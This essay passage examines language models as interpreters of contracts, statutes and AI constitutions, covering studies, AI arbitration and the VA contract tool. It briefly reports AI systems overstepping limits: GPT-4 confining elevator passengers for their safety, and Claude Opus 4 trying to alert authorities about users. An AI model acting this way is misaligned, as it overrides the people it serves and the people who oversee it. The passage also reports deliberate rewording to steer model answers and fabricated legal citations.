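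Brandon Waldon and colleagues set out to get the opposite answer to Newsom's questions, as a lawyer who wants a particular result might, and succeeded by changing them slightly. This shows that someone can manipulate a model, but not how often an honest user would get a different answer by accident.

Purushothama and colleagues asked language models 138 questions about whether a policy covered a customer, wording each question in nine ways without changing its literal content. The plainest version asked for a "yes or no" answer. Others reversed this to "no or yes", offered lettered options, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and question. Five of those nine involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

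These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were. In one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the policy did not cover the customer, a question that is hard for people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. Someone with money at stake could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped, just as judges can choose the dictionary that supports their reading.

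Most of the 15 models had little training beyond reading large amounts of text. The researchers chose such models because Newsom's argument relies on how much text a model has read. In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was relatively stable when it used its "reasoning" mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Newer models have therefore reduced this weakness, at least for insurance questions. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that commercial reasoning models sometimes gave a different answer about who should win a court case when they received exactly the same prompt again.

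### Do models understand words as ordinary people do?

Waldon and colleagues had already asked more than 1,300 people in the United States about the insurance disputes, collecting about 30 answers for each. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, presumably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. The question was about the phrase "internal source", which fits a bathtub well, so GPT-4 may have based its answer on that phrase alone.

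On the plain yes-or-no question, the strength of GPT-4's preference explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. It predicted the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 79% for the best of the other models. The 83% figure slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because Purushothama and colleagues used the human answers to set the cutoff between "no" and "yes".

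Eric Martínez got similar results with questions from real American cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where a clear majority of laypeople agreed. He concluded that models can track popular opinion at least as well as courts do, since judges and lawyers also often differ from laypeople. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when. Which point matters more depends on what the judge would do without the model. It could improve on her intuition if her intuition is wrong more often, but it would be a poor substitute for a survey she could afford to commission.

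GPT-5's answers were more stable, but Petersen and colleagues found that they still correlated too weakly with people's answers. A judge who repeatedly gets the same answer from a newer model has therefore learned little about what most people would say.

### Hiding a clause to create a right answer

Even if a model agreed perfectly with the public about what words mean, that would help only where ordinary meaning settles the case. If two companies dispute a supply contract, the court wants to know what those companies agreed to, and the public cannot tell it that. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein objected that no experiment can show whether a method like Arbel and Hoffman's gives correct results, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

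In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) created a ground truth from real signed contracts. They hid one clause in each contract and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers then chose the most likely outcome from four options, and the hidden clause determined which was right.

In one problem, a musician hurts himself in a fall and cancels a concert that an agency had arranged, and the question is whether the agency is still entitled to its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The researchers gave this and two similar problems to 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

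| Who answered | What they could read | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | The contract without the hidden clause | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | The contract without the hidden clause | 59% |
| Models | The contract without the hidden clause | 88% |
| Models | A version rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Models | Only the contract's title | 68% |

The models did much better than the lawyers, but the last row suggests that much of their success came from familiarity with the usual terms of such contracts. Reading the contract helped the models most in the musician's case, where their accuracy was barely above chance without it. However, that contract included another clause, visible to every reader, which stated that "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". Only 32% of the public chose the right answer, compared with more than 90% for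 the leading models. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from reading a long document thoroughly, which is useful but is not the same as inferring an agreement that the contract doesn't state.

The models did badly on a follow-up question about a supply contract for bottles. A hidden clause let the manufacturer charge the current market price for unsold stock, or else the cost of materials plus storage. In 84 runs, a model correctly decided that the customer must pay, but it never identified the right price. In most of them, the model picked the price listed at the start of the contract.

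Arbel and Hoffman then tested the six models on 119 other contracts, most of which companies had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. Two of the models had finished training before nearly all of these filings, so they could not have memorised those contracts. Overall, the models were right 87% of the time. They were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial practice, but only about 60% of the time when it departed from that practice, as when one company let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without asking the company. These last two figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

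Models are most likely to assume the opposite of what a clause says when the clause is unusual, and a company that bargains for such a clause probably cares about it more than about the standard ones. Asking several models gives limited protection, because all six models tested missed the same five clauses and often chose the same wrong answer. Kota found similar shared mistakes when testing models on Kalshi's questions.

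The researchers also asked the models which side should win in disputes over 145 contracts. For the disputes that models usually got wrong without the contract, showing them the contract raised their accuracy from 26% to 49%. This supports the claim that the models use the text, but 49% is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers.

The experiment also differs from most lawsuits because the parties had agreed on an answer and written it down in the clause that was hidden. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their results are weak evidence about cases where the parties would have disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap, and they suspect that most real disputes are of this kind. For example, two partners who promised a bonus for "satisfactory" work may never have had the same idea of what that meant. Grimmelmann and his co-authors' objection still applies to such cases,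 because there is no hidden clause to check the model against.

### The elevator and the constitution

AI companies also write rules in ordinary language for their own models. In 2023, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models, with principles on matters such as privacy and harm. Anthropic describes a training method in which a model judges responses against these principles, and developers use its judgements to train the model further. The model's interpretation of a principle therefore affects how it later behaves.

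*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an exchange in which GPT-4 played an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. A couple who seemed unaware of this got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that further confinement could do more harm than good. "Harm" can include both infection and imprisonment, and the First Law does not specify which is worse.

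He and colleagues measured disagreement about such rules with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share p of a panel answers "yes" when asked whether a response complies with a rule, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The table compares this with Dong and colleagues' measure of ambiguity, 4m(1 − m), assuming that every reader gives a definite answer.

| Split in a panel of ten | Entropy in bits | 4m(1 − m) |
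|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 5 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures are similar, though entropy reacts more strongly to a single dissenter. He and colleagues' formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, which determines the unit. They appear to have used bits, because they pick out cases with an entropy of at least 0.9, and with natural logarithms the entropy of a yes-or-no question cannot exceed about 0.69.

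The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five open models from 2024 and 2025 whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models lacked consensus in more than half of the conversations. For a few, they lacked consensus in more than 85%, including a rule requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

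A lack of consensus here means that at least one of the five models disagreed with the others. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations (0.87^5 ≈ 0.5). Models that mostly agree could therefore produce this result, but if developers trained on the verdicts of just one model, those verdicts would still depend partly on which model they picked.

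Adapting the rules may also have increased disagreement. Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing the better of two responses, but the researchers turned them into requirements that a single response had to meet. A requirement to indicate a desire for humanity's benefit doesn't meaningfully apply to a pasta recipe, yet each model still had to give a verdict. As with the homework policy that did not mention quizzes, readers have to guess how to treat a case the rule does not address.

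*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that the models generally read rules broadly and that a different interpretive strategy could reverse their verdicts. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in a blog post, *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, that a broad reading might explain some surprising behaviour by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes tried to alert the authorities when it concluded that a user was doing something "egregiously immoral". One principle in the constitution favours responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a user could seem to satisfy it. This explanation is speculative, and the research paper concedes that such a causal link is difficult to establish.

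### Can canons and better drafting reduce disagreement?

He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. They tested each on 5,000 conversations, but only for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement in that part of the study.

One way to reduce disagreement among the five models was to give them all the same instruction on how to interpret a rule. The researchers wrote 12 such instructions, modelled on legal canons. One required a narrow reading, much as textualists prefer, and another required a broad reading that followed the rule's purpose. The models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. But the right canon depended on the rule, and while many canons helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Someone therefore has to choose a canon for each rule, and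 that choice can change the verdict.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Here the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5, which applied each of the 12 canons in turn. A smaller model proposed new versions of a rule, and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement, repeating this until disagreement stopped falling much. They also trained the smaller model, rewarding it for revisions that reduced disagreement and stayed close to the original wording. The table gives three of the results.

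| Original requirement for a response | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | 0.345 | "not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |

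An entropy of 0.413 is about what the panel would score if one of its 12 readings differed from the rest in every conversation. An entropy of 0.033 corresponds to one reading differing in about one conversation in 12.

Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table. A lawyer might disagree, because the revised rule on torture replaces a duty to oppose it with a duty not to support it. A pasta recipe does not oppose torture, but it clearly does not support it either, so the new rule is much easier to apply to ordinary conversations. A neutral history of medieval punishments would also comply, although the original rule might have required some criticism. At least part of the agreement on how to apply the revised rule seems to arise because it requires less of the response.

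Low entropy also does not mean the readers agree on the right answer. A badly drafted rule that every response violated would score a perfect 0. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intention, and that people sometimes have good reasons to keep a rule ambiguous. The rule's author would have to check the new wording against real decisions, including some where all the readings agreed.

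The five models on the panel were much weaker than today's leading systems, which may disagree at a different rate. All six of Arbel and Hoffman's newer models chose the right answer for 87 of 119 contracts, which suggests that a panel of newer models might also agree more often about the constitution. But contracts follow familiar patterns, while there are few precedents for what "humanity's benefit" requires of a chatbot.

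### Do models follow the law more strictly than judges?

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges the file of an appeal from an international criminal court and varied details that should not have affected the result. According to Arbel and Hoffman's summary, the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision changed by 45 percentage points with the defendant's identity, which was legally irrelevant. A weak precedent had no detectable effect.

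In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and reported the opposite pattern. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Prompting it to decide more like a human judge made little difference. Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules and disregards everything else. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they reported that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time in a case about a road accident, whereas federal judges had done so about half the time.

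Many people would prefer the model in these experiments. Two defendants who did the same thing should not get different verdicts because one is more likeable, and a judge could hardly defend that difference in a written opinion. Schauer's argument for following rules is also strongest when the people who make exceptions are biased.

The case for human judges is that sympathy sometimes alerts them to a bad result, such as punishing the sheriff who arrested a mail carrier. Experiments that change an irrelevant fact about a defendant don't test whether a model would also notice such a result. It might, because the law includes a presumption against absurd results.

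Language models do not always read rules strictly. The models that He and colleagues studied tended to read rules broadly, and GPT-4 read a ban on harm so broadly that it locked two people in an elevator. A user who wants a strict reading may have to ask for one and check that the model complies.

A language model can go through the steps of a legal test without those steps determining its answer. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it to, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 went through these steps in most cases, even when the prompt did not list them, and its reasoning scored between average and good for completeness. But its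 accuracy at predicting outcomes reflected which outcome was more common, rather than the legal test. For example, if the court finds a violation in 80 of 100 cases, a model that always predicts a violation is right 80 times, and it can still write out all four steps in the 20 cases it gets wrong.

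## Should a machine's reading of a contract bind the parties?

Courts usually enforce an arbitrator's award even if the arbitrator misread the contract. The parties choose the arbitrator, who acts as a private judge, and by agreeing to arbitrate they accept that the arbitrator may be wrong. A model's accuracy therefore can't settle whether its reading should bind anyone. Even a model that reads contracts better than most lawyers has no authority over companies that never agreed to use it.

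The Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had "delegated part of his decision-making power", as quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). The claimants had sought C$1,225,000 from a health authority for services, and Jeanniot dismissed their claim at a preliminary stage in August 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal authority in his award, including three court decisions and a scholarly article. The court would not annul the award for an error of law, which is not a ground for annulment in Quebec.

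Jeanniot said he had decided the case and written the award himself, then asked the tool for more authorities and trusted what it supplied. If so, the tool may have had no effect on who won. But he could not have relied on decisions that did not exist, so the losing side never learned his real legal reasons. The court ordered the parties to appoint someone else.

Nobody in that case had agreed to let a machine decide. The argument for binding parties who do agree is stronger, though not everywhere. In France only a natural person can be an arbitrator, and Mayer Brown expects that a French court could annul an award if AI had in effect replaced the person who signed it.

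### Advice to a judge

Judge Newsom gave language models much less power when he consulted them. His question to ChatGPT about "landscaping" arose in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A landscaper had installed a trampoline level with the ground in a client's garden, a child was hurt on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him. ChatGPT answered that this work could be landscaping. But the landscaper had said in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment, and the court ruled for the insurer on that basis. Newsom described his experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

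Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would increase his sentence. Earlier decisions had already settled the question. Newsom nevertheless asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each, and found that the answers varied in detail but had the same core meaning.

He rejected the idea that a judge should ask a model a question and mechanically apply the answer. A model that a judge consults without deferring to it has roughly the authority of a dictionary. The judge still has to defend the result in a signed opinion, and the losing side can attack how the judge phrased the questions.

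### A draft for an arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which received 580,000 cases in 2025, uses a model to write the first draft of the decision in some disputes. It launched this AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone, and has since opened it to commercial disputes. The model was trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

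Both parties must opt in to AI arbitration. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* gives the fee as US$2,500, including the human arbitrator's pay. The parties exchange written arguments at intervals of ten business days. The model summarises each side's claims and evidence, and both sides can correct the summaries. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and either party can reject the choice. The model then analyses the issues and drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing.

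According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft. They can correct its account of their claims, but they don't learn how it read the contract until the award is final. Only the human arbitrator can catch a misreading before then. Mondaq found no firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator has to review the submissions.

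There is little evidence on results. Citing "early results", the AAA claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. But it was already advertising a saving of more than 35% in October 2025, before the launch, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026. The figures must originally have come from tests or forecasts, and the AAA still doesn't state on its page how many awards the tool has produced.

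### Cheap decisions and reluctant debtors

The best argument for making a machine's reading binding is that people could pursue claims they now abandon. Law360 (2025) notes that small construction claims with many documents can cost too much to be worth pursuing. Suppose a roofer has a 60% chance of winning and arbitration would cost him US$6,000, which he can't recover. Any claim below US$10,000 isn't worth bringing, because 60% of that sum is less than his costs. If those costs fall by 35% to US$3,900, the threshold drops to US$6,500. An US$8,000 claim would then be worth bringing, but a US$5,000 claim still wouldn't.

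A human arbitrator could also decide such claims from documents for a low fixed fee. Using the machine saves money only to the extent that the arbitrator spends less time on the award, so the parties save least when the arbitrator checks the draft thoroughly. But a hurried check of a competent draft may be much better for the roofer than no decision. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company that launched a similar service in August, promises a decision in less than two months for a fixed fee.

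The need for both sides to agree to use the AI arbitrator limits this benefit. The customer who owes US$8,000 gains when the claim is too expensive to bring, and so has good reason to refuse if the roofer proposes the AI arbitrator after they fall out. Quinn Emanuel partly attributes the lack of awards to this requirement.

The obvious solution is for the parties to agree in the contract to be bound by the machine's reading, before either knows who will owe what. Two builders can reasonably do this. A customer who accepts standard terms to open an account has agreed in a much weaker sense, because she probably didn't read the clause and couldn't have changed it.

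Cheaper decisions can also weaken customers' bargaining position. Many American companies require customers to arbitrate individually and give up class actions, but the company pays most of the filing fee, which can be a couple of thousand dollars per case. Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of claims at once. The National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) reports just under 105,000 such demands at the American Arbitration Association in 2025. At US$2,000 each, 1,000 claims would cost a company US$2 million, whether or not they were justified. If a machine cut the fee to US$200, the company would owe US$200,000 and have less reason to settle. That would protect companies from weak claims, but it would also make it harder for customers with good claims to get a settlement.

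Companies that agree in advance to let a model interpret their contract also cannot know which version they will get. The AAA's tool had reached release 1.6 within about a year, and a supply contract that names it may run for ten. People who agree to human arbitration usually don't know who will decide either, but once a dispute arises they can look up the proposed arbitrator's career and object. Companies already committed to the AAA's tool can still reject the human arbitrator, but they cannot reject the model.

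### Who answers for the interpretation?

Pasquale objects to automated interpretation mainly because he thinks a person must be responsible for the interpretation. He argues that people who lose a legal dispute are owed reasons, in ordinary language, from someone accountable for them. He accepts some legal software, such as a chatbot that issues fishing licences, but prefers tools that help lawyers to tools that replace them.

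Language models have weakened part of this argument since he made it in 2019, because they can write reasons in fluent English. But those reasons may not be what determined the answer, in which case they are no more genuine than Jeanniot's citations. People also rationalise decisions they reached on other grounds, but they can be questioned about an earlier ruling and can lose future work if their explanation is poor.

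Human arbitrators often fall short of Pasquale's standard too. In American commercial arbitration, they need not give reasons unless the parties ask for them in time, and the law generally protects them from lawsuits over their decisions. The AAA's arrangement formally meets his standard because a named person issues the award, but it does so in practice only if that person could explain the interpretation without going back to the draft. The International Chamber of Commerce, another major arbitration body, will soon publish a framework that keeps the decision with the arbitrator, as Bolado (2026) reports in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*.

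Another objection is that law improves when judges disagree in public. The American appeals courts that disagree about "undue hardship" can read one another's opinions. In *Quoine*, Mance's dissent gave later courts an alternative to the majority's approach. A model that gives the same answer every time produces no dissents, and one trained on old awards will tend to repeat old practice. But most arbitration is private and its awards do not bind later arbitrators, so human arbitrators develop the law very little. The objection is a good reason to keep new and important questions in court, but it has little force against a machine that decides the roofer's claim, which no court would otherwise have heard.

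The objection about repeated bias is harder to answer. Suppose 1,000 disputes involve the same standard clause. If one arbitrator in ten misreads it and a different arbitrator hears each case, about 100 awards will be wrong. If a single model has a one-in-ten chance of misreading the clause, it will get either none of the awards wrong or all of them. The average number of wrong awards is the same, but with the model there is a 10% chance that every party on one side of that clause loses. The AAA has more than 4,900 arbitrators and mediators, so a party who suspects one of them of bias can ask for another. A second model may not help, because models often share mistakes.

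A mistake repeated across many cases is easier to correct for everyone once somebody finds it, as with Robodebt. But private awards make it hard to find. A company with 1,000 disputes will soon notice how the model tends to interpret ambiguous terms and can write its next contracts accordingly, while each customer sees only one result.

### The drafter's advantage

A company can gain more by supplying both the contract and the software that interprets it than by supplying the contract alone. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, partly to encourage clear drafting, but software that applies the term automatically can be set to favor the company.

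Suppose a car hire firm can charge US$150 for "excessive wear", and 1,000 cars a year come back with marks. Reasonable people could disagree on whether these marks are excessive. The firm could instead write a precise term that covers 300 of those cars. The figures for the neutral arbitrator assume that half the marks count as excessive.

| Wording | Who applies it | Cars charged | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
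| "Scratches longer than 5 cm" | Anyone | 300 | US$45,000 |
| "Excessive wear" | A neutral arbitrator | 500 | US$75,000 |
| "Excessive wear" | A court that resolves doubts against the firm | 0 | US$0 |
| "Excessive wear" | The firm's own software | 1,000 | US$150,000 |

The firm earns more by writing the precise term if it expects the court's approach, but it earns most by staying vague if its own software interprets the contract. It could also make the software lenient when it wants customers and strict when it needs cash, without changing the contract. A customer could still sue, but few would over US$150.

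American lawyers have had a similar argument about government agencies. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's interpretation of its own overtime pay regulation because that interpretation was not plainly wrong. Critics, eventually including Justice Scalia, who had written the *Auer* opinion, objected that an agency expecting such deference has a reason to write vague regulations and decide later what they mean. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court kept the doctrine but narrowed it. Judges must first try to work out a regulation's meaning themselves, and may defer to the agency only if the regulation is still unclear and the agency's reading is reasonable.

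Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion in *Kisor*, doubted the critics' theory because there was no real evidence that agencies had written vague rules for this purpose. The same caution applies to the hire firm, since its behaviour is only predicted from its incentives. But a company has a stronger incentive than an agency, because it earns money from each doubtful charge and doesn't have to publish a draft of its terms for comment.

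An independent model removes only some of the firm's advantage. Before the firm prints its contract, it can try 50 versions of the clause on the model and keep the one the model reads most favourably to the firm. Since small changes in wording can change a model's answer, this could work even if the model has no bias towards companies. The firm can't do this with a human arbitrator whom the parties will choose only after a dispute begins.

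### One party's tool at Veterans Affairs

The US government used a model to decide which of its own contracts it might cancel. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, worked on part of the VA's review. He belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that he finished the first version of his tool on his second day.

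The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model, and labelled contracts that seemed unnecessary "munchable". It was supposed to spare "direct patient care", but ProPublica found that the instructions left important terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits". The tool marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because it was several steps away from patients. Another contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The tool found none of the details it was meant to extract, treated the contract as administrative support, and marked it as munchable.

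The model flagged more than 500 contracts partly because the VA's own staff could supposedly do the work, although the agency had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. It also valued around 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, when some were worth only US$35,000. Lavingia's team had revised the instructions after earlier errors, but ProPublica found that the revisions dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

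The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and that he would never recommend simply following his program's output. The VA also said its staff reviewed the contracts several times. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions, which is the problem Pasquale warned about. Two senators asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

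Unlike an arbitrator, the VA's tool did not settle a disagreement about what the contracts required. One party used it to judge whether it still needed the contracts, and American government contracts normally let the government withdraw for its own convenience. Neither the suppliers nor the patients who depended on the lifts had agreed to the use of the model. The VA was entitled to use software to choose which contracts to examine first, but it had much less reason to rely on the model's label, since the model had not processed most of the text and had no information about the hospitals.

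### Which contracts suit a binding machine?

The case for binding the parties is strongest in small disputes between businesses of similar size that both know what they are choosing. If two builders disagree about whether an invoice covers extra work, they can reasonably accept a quick, human-checked answer with no right of appeal, because an appeal could cost more than the invoice. The AAA considers its tool unsuitable for complex or subjective disputes with live witnesses, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). Clauses that depend on someone's personal taste raise further problems.

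Consumer and employment contracts need a different arrangement, because one side writes the terms, chooses the software and has thousands of similar disputes. A machine's reading could bind the company but leave the customer free to reject it and take the dispute to a person. Similarly, final decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which are made by people, bind a bank only if the customer accepts them. Customers satisfied with the machine's reading would still get a quick, cheap answer. The arrangement would also make vague wording less profitable, but only if customers know they can refuse.

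Large or unusual contracts should stay with human judges and arbitrators, because the parties can afford them and models are least reliable on unusual clauses. If a dispute over such a clause raises a new legal question, a published judgment also helps people outside the case. Companies can still get a model's reading before they spend money on lawyers. The AAA's Resolution Simulator, for example, produces a non-binding result from one side's documents.

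## Should machines make aesthetic judgements?

In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a man had agreed to buy an enlarged portrait of his dead daughter, but did not have to pay unless it satisfied him. He disliked the result, and the seller could not find out clearly what was wrong. The seller had the artist change the picture, but the father refused to look at it again until the trial, where he found the same faults. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the father. It said that the portrait might be excellent and that perhaps he ought to have accepted it, but that under the contract he was "the only person who had the right to decide this question".

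*Sufficiency Of Genuine Dissatisfaction*, a legal treatise excerpt on Chest of Books, gives the general rule that if a contract involves personal taste, genuine dissatisfaction is enough to avoid payment, even if a reasonable person would have been satisfied. A model's score of 9.5 out of 10 for the portrait would therefore have been irrelevant. A court could still ask whether the father was only pretending to dislike it, but the evidence would come from his behaviour, not from the picture. A smart contract could hold the money until he pressed a button to approve the portrait, but it could not check whether he was honest.

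### A building that was not interesting enough

Public rules can also depend on taste, and they bind people who never agreed to them. In 1988 M. Bruce Anderson applied to build a row of shops in Issaquah, Washington, where the city's code called for "interesting" projects with "harmonious" colours and windows of "appropriate proportions". *Anderson v. City of Issaquah* (1993), a Washington Court of Appeals decision, recounts that the city's development commission disliked his plan for off-white stucco and a blue metal roof. He offered brick, a tile roof, and grey walls with "Tahoe" blue trim, but a commissioner worried that the blue might be too dark. When he asked for clearer guidelines, another commissioner suggested that he drive along Gilman Boulevard to look at good and bad examples. After spending nine months and about US$250,000, he refused to make most of the further changes, and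 the commission rejected the building.

The court ordered the city to approve it. The code was unconstitutionally vague because it left the commissioners with only their own feelings about what suited Issaquah. One of them had driven down the boulevard and noted brick, tile, earth tones and sloping roofs, but the city had approved a petrol station, a strip mall and a car-parts shop there that lacked these features. The judges did not object to aesthetic rules in general, and mentioned two other cities whose codes illustrate their criteria with drawings and photographs. MRSC's *Design Review*, a guide for local governments in Washington, calls the question of how far a city may regulate design "far from settled".

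The commissioner with the notes was inferring a standard from examples by hand, as a developer does by training a model on photographs of approved buildings. A developer could train a model on every building in the city, and Anderson could have tested his drawings on it before paying for another revision. But he would still have been guessing at a standard the city had never written down, which the court held he should not have to do. Issaquah could meet that objection by choosing the photographs itself and explaining what each one shows.

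### Judges of circus posters

In *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.* (1903), US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes worried about whether judges were competent to assess art. A printing company had copied a competitor's circus posters, and the lower courts had refused to protect them by copyright. The trial judge called them "tawdry pictures". Holmes upheld the copyright and warned that it would be "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law" to judge the worth of pictures. *Commentary on Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co. (1903)* (Bracha, 2008) quotes his two reasons. Judges would miss some works of genius because their novelty repelled people at first. Holmes suspected this would have happened with Goya's etchings and Manet's paintings. Judges would also deny protection to pictures that pleased a public less educated than themselves.

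Judges can't always avoid making aesthetic judgements. *A Dangerous Undertaking* (Faulkner, 2013) describes a federal judge who made one when graffiti artists asked for an injunction to protect their work. A language model has at least one advantage over him, because its training text includes a great deal of art criticism. But that criticism covers existing art, so a model may be no better than a lawyer at recognising the next Goya.

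### Why a checklist cannot define "delicate"

Issaquah could have replaced "interesting" with a list of features that a program can check. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) argued that no such list could replace an aesthetic term, by which he meant one that takes taste or perceptiveness to apply, such as "delicate", "balanced" or "graceful". A person with perfect eyesight can see that a vase is pink and still fail to see that it is graceful.

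Sibley compared aesthetic words such as "delicate" with "intelligent". If a woman masters facts quickly and solves hard mathematical problems, each counts in favour of calling her intelligent, and with enough such evidence nobody could deny it. Even "contract" works in roughly this way, because an offer and an acceptance normally make a contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it. "Delicate" doesn't work this way, because a vase can be pale, slim and gently curved and still be merely insipid. Similarly, a regular metre can give one poem its power and make another monotonous. Open texture leaves some cases undecided, but Sibley's claim goes further because it applies even to a vase that everyone agrees is delicate.

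He did accept that features can rule out an aesthetic term: a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. He also accepted that features can support a term in a few simple cases, such as glassware, where thinner usually means more delicate. A program with fixed criteria can therefore reliably reject some designs, but it can seldom establish that a design has the quality the rule requires. Issaquah could have banned bright colours and required a break in any wall longer than ten metres. Anderson would have known what to draw, and a program could have checked his plans in seconds. But the program could still pass a dull building, and it would fail a beautiful one with a long plain wall. A city may reasonably accept those errors in return for treating applicants fairly, but it should not claim that the program measures whether buildings are interesting.

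It is harder to say whether a model trained on human verdicts makes aesthetic judgements. Sibley imagined a man without taste who studies art carefully and works out some generalisations. He often gives the right answer, though "he has not seen, but guessed". A slight change in the object can ruin his calculations, and a false explanation can easily fool him. A model could be like this man. However, Sibley also thought that people learn words like "graceful" from examples rather than rules, and a model learns from examples too. His argument is therefore much stronger against the checklist than against the model. It also suggests two experiments, which would test whether the model's verdict holds after small changes to the work and after a misleading explanation.

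### Critics, pleasure and first-hand experience

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the standard of taste is the shared verdict of good critics, who have practice, sharp perception and few prejudices, and have compared many works. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

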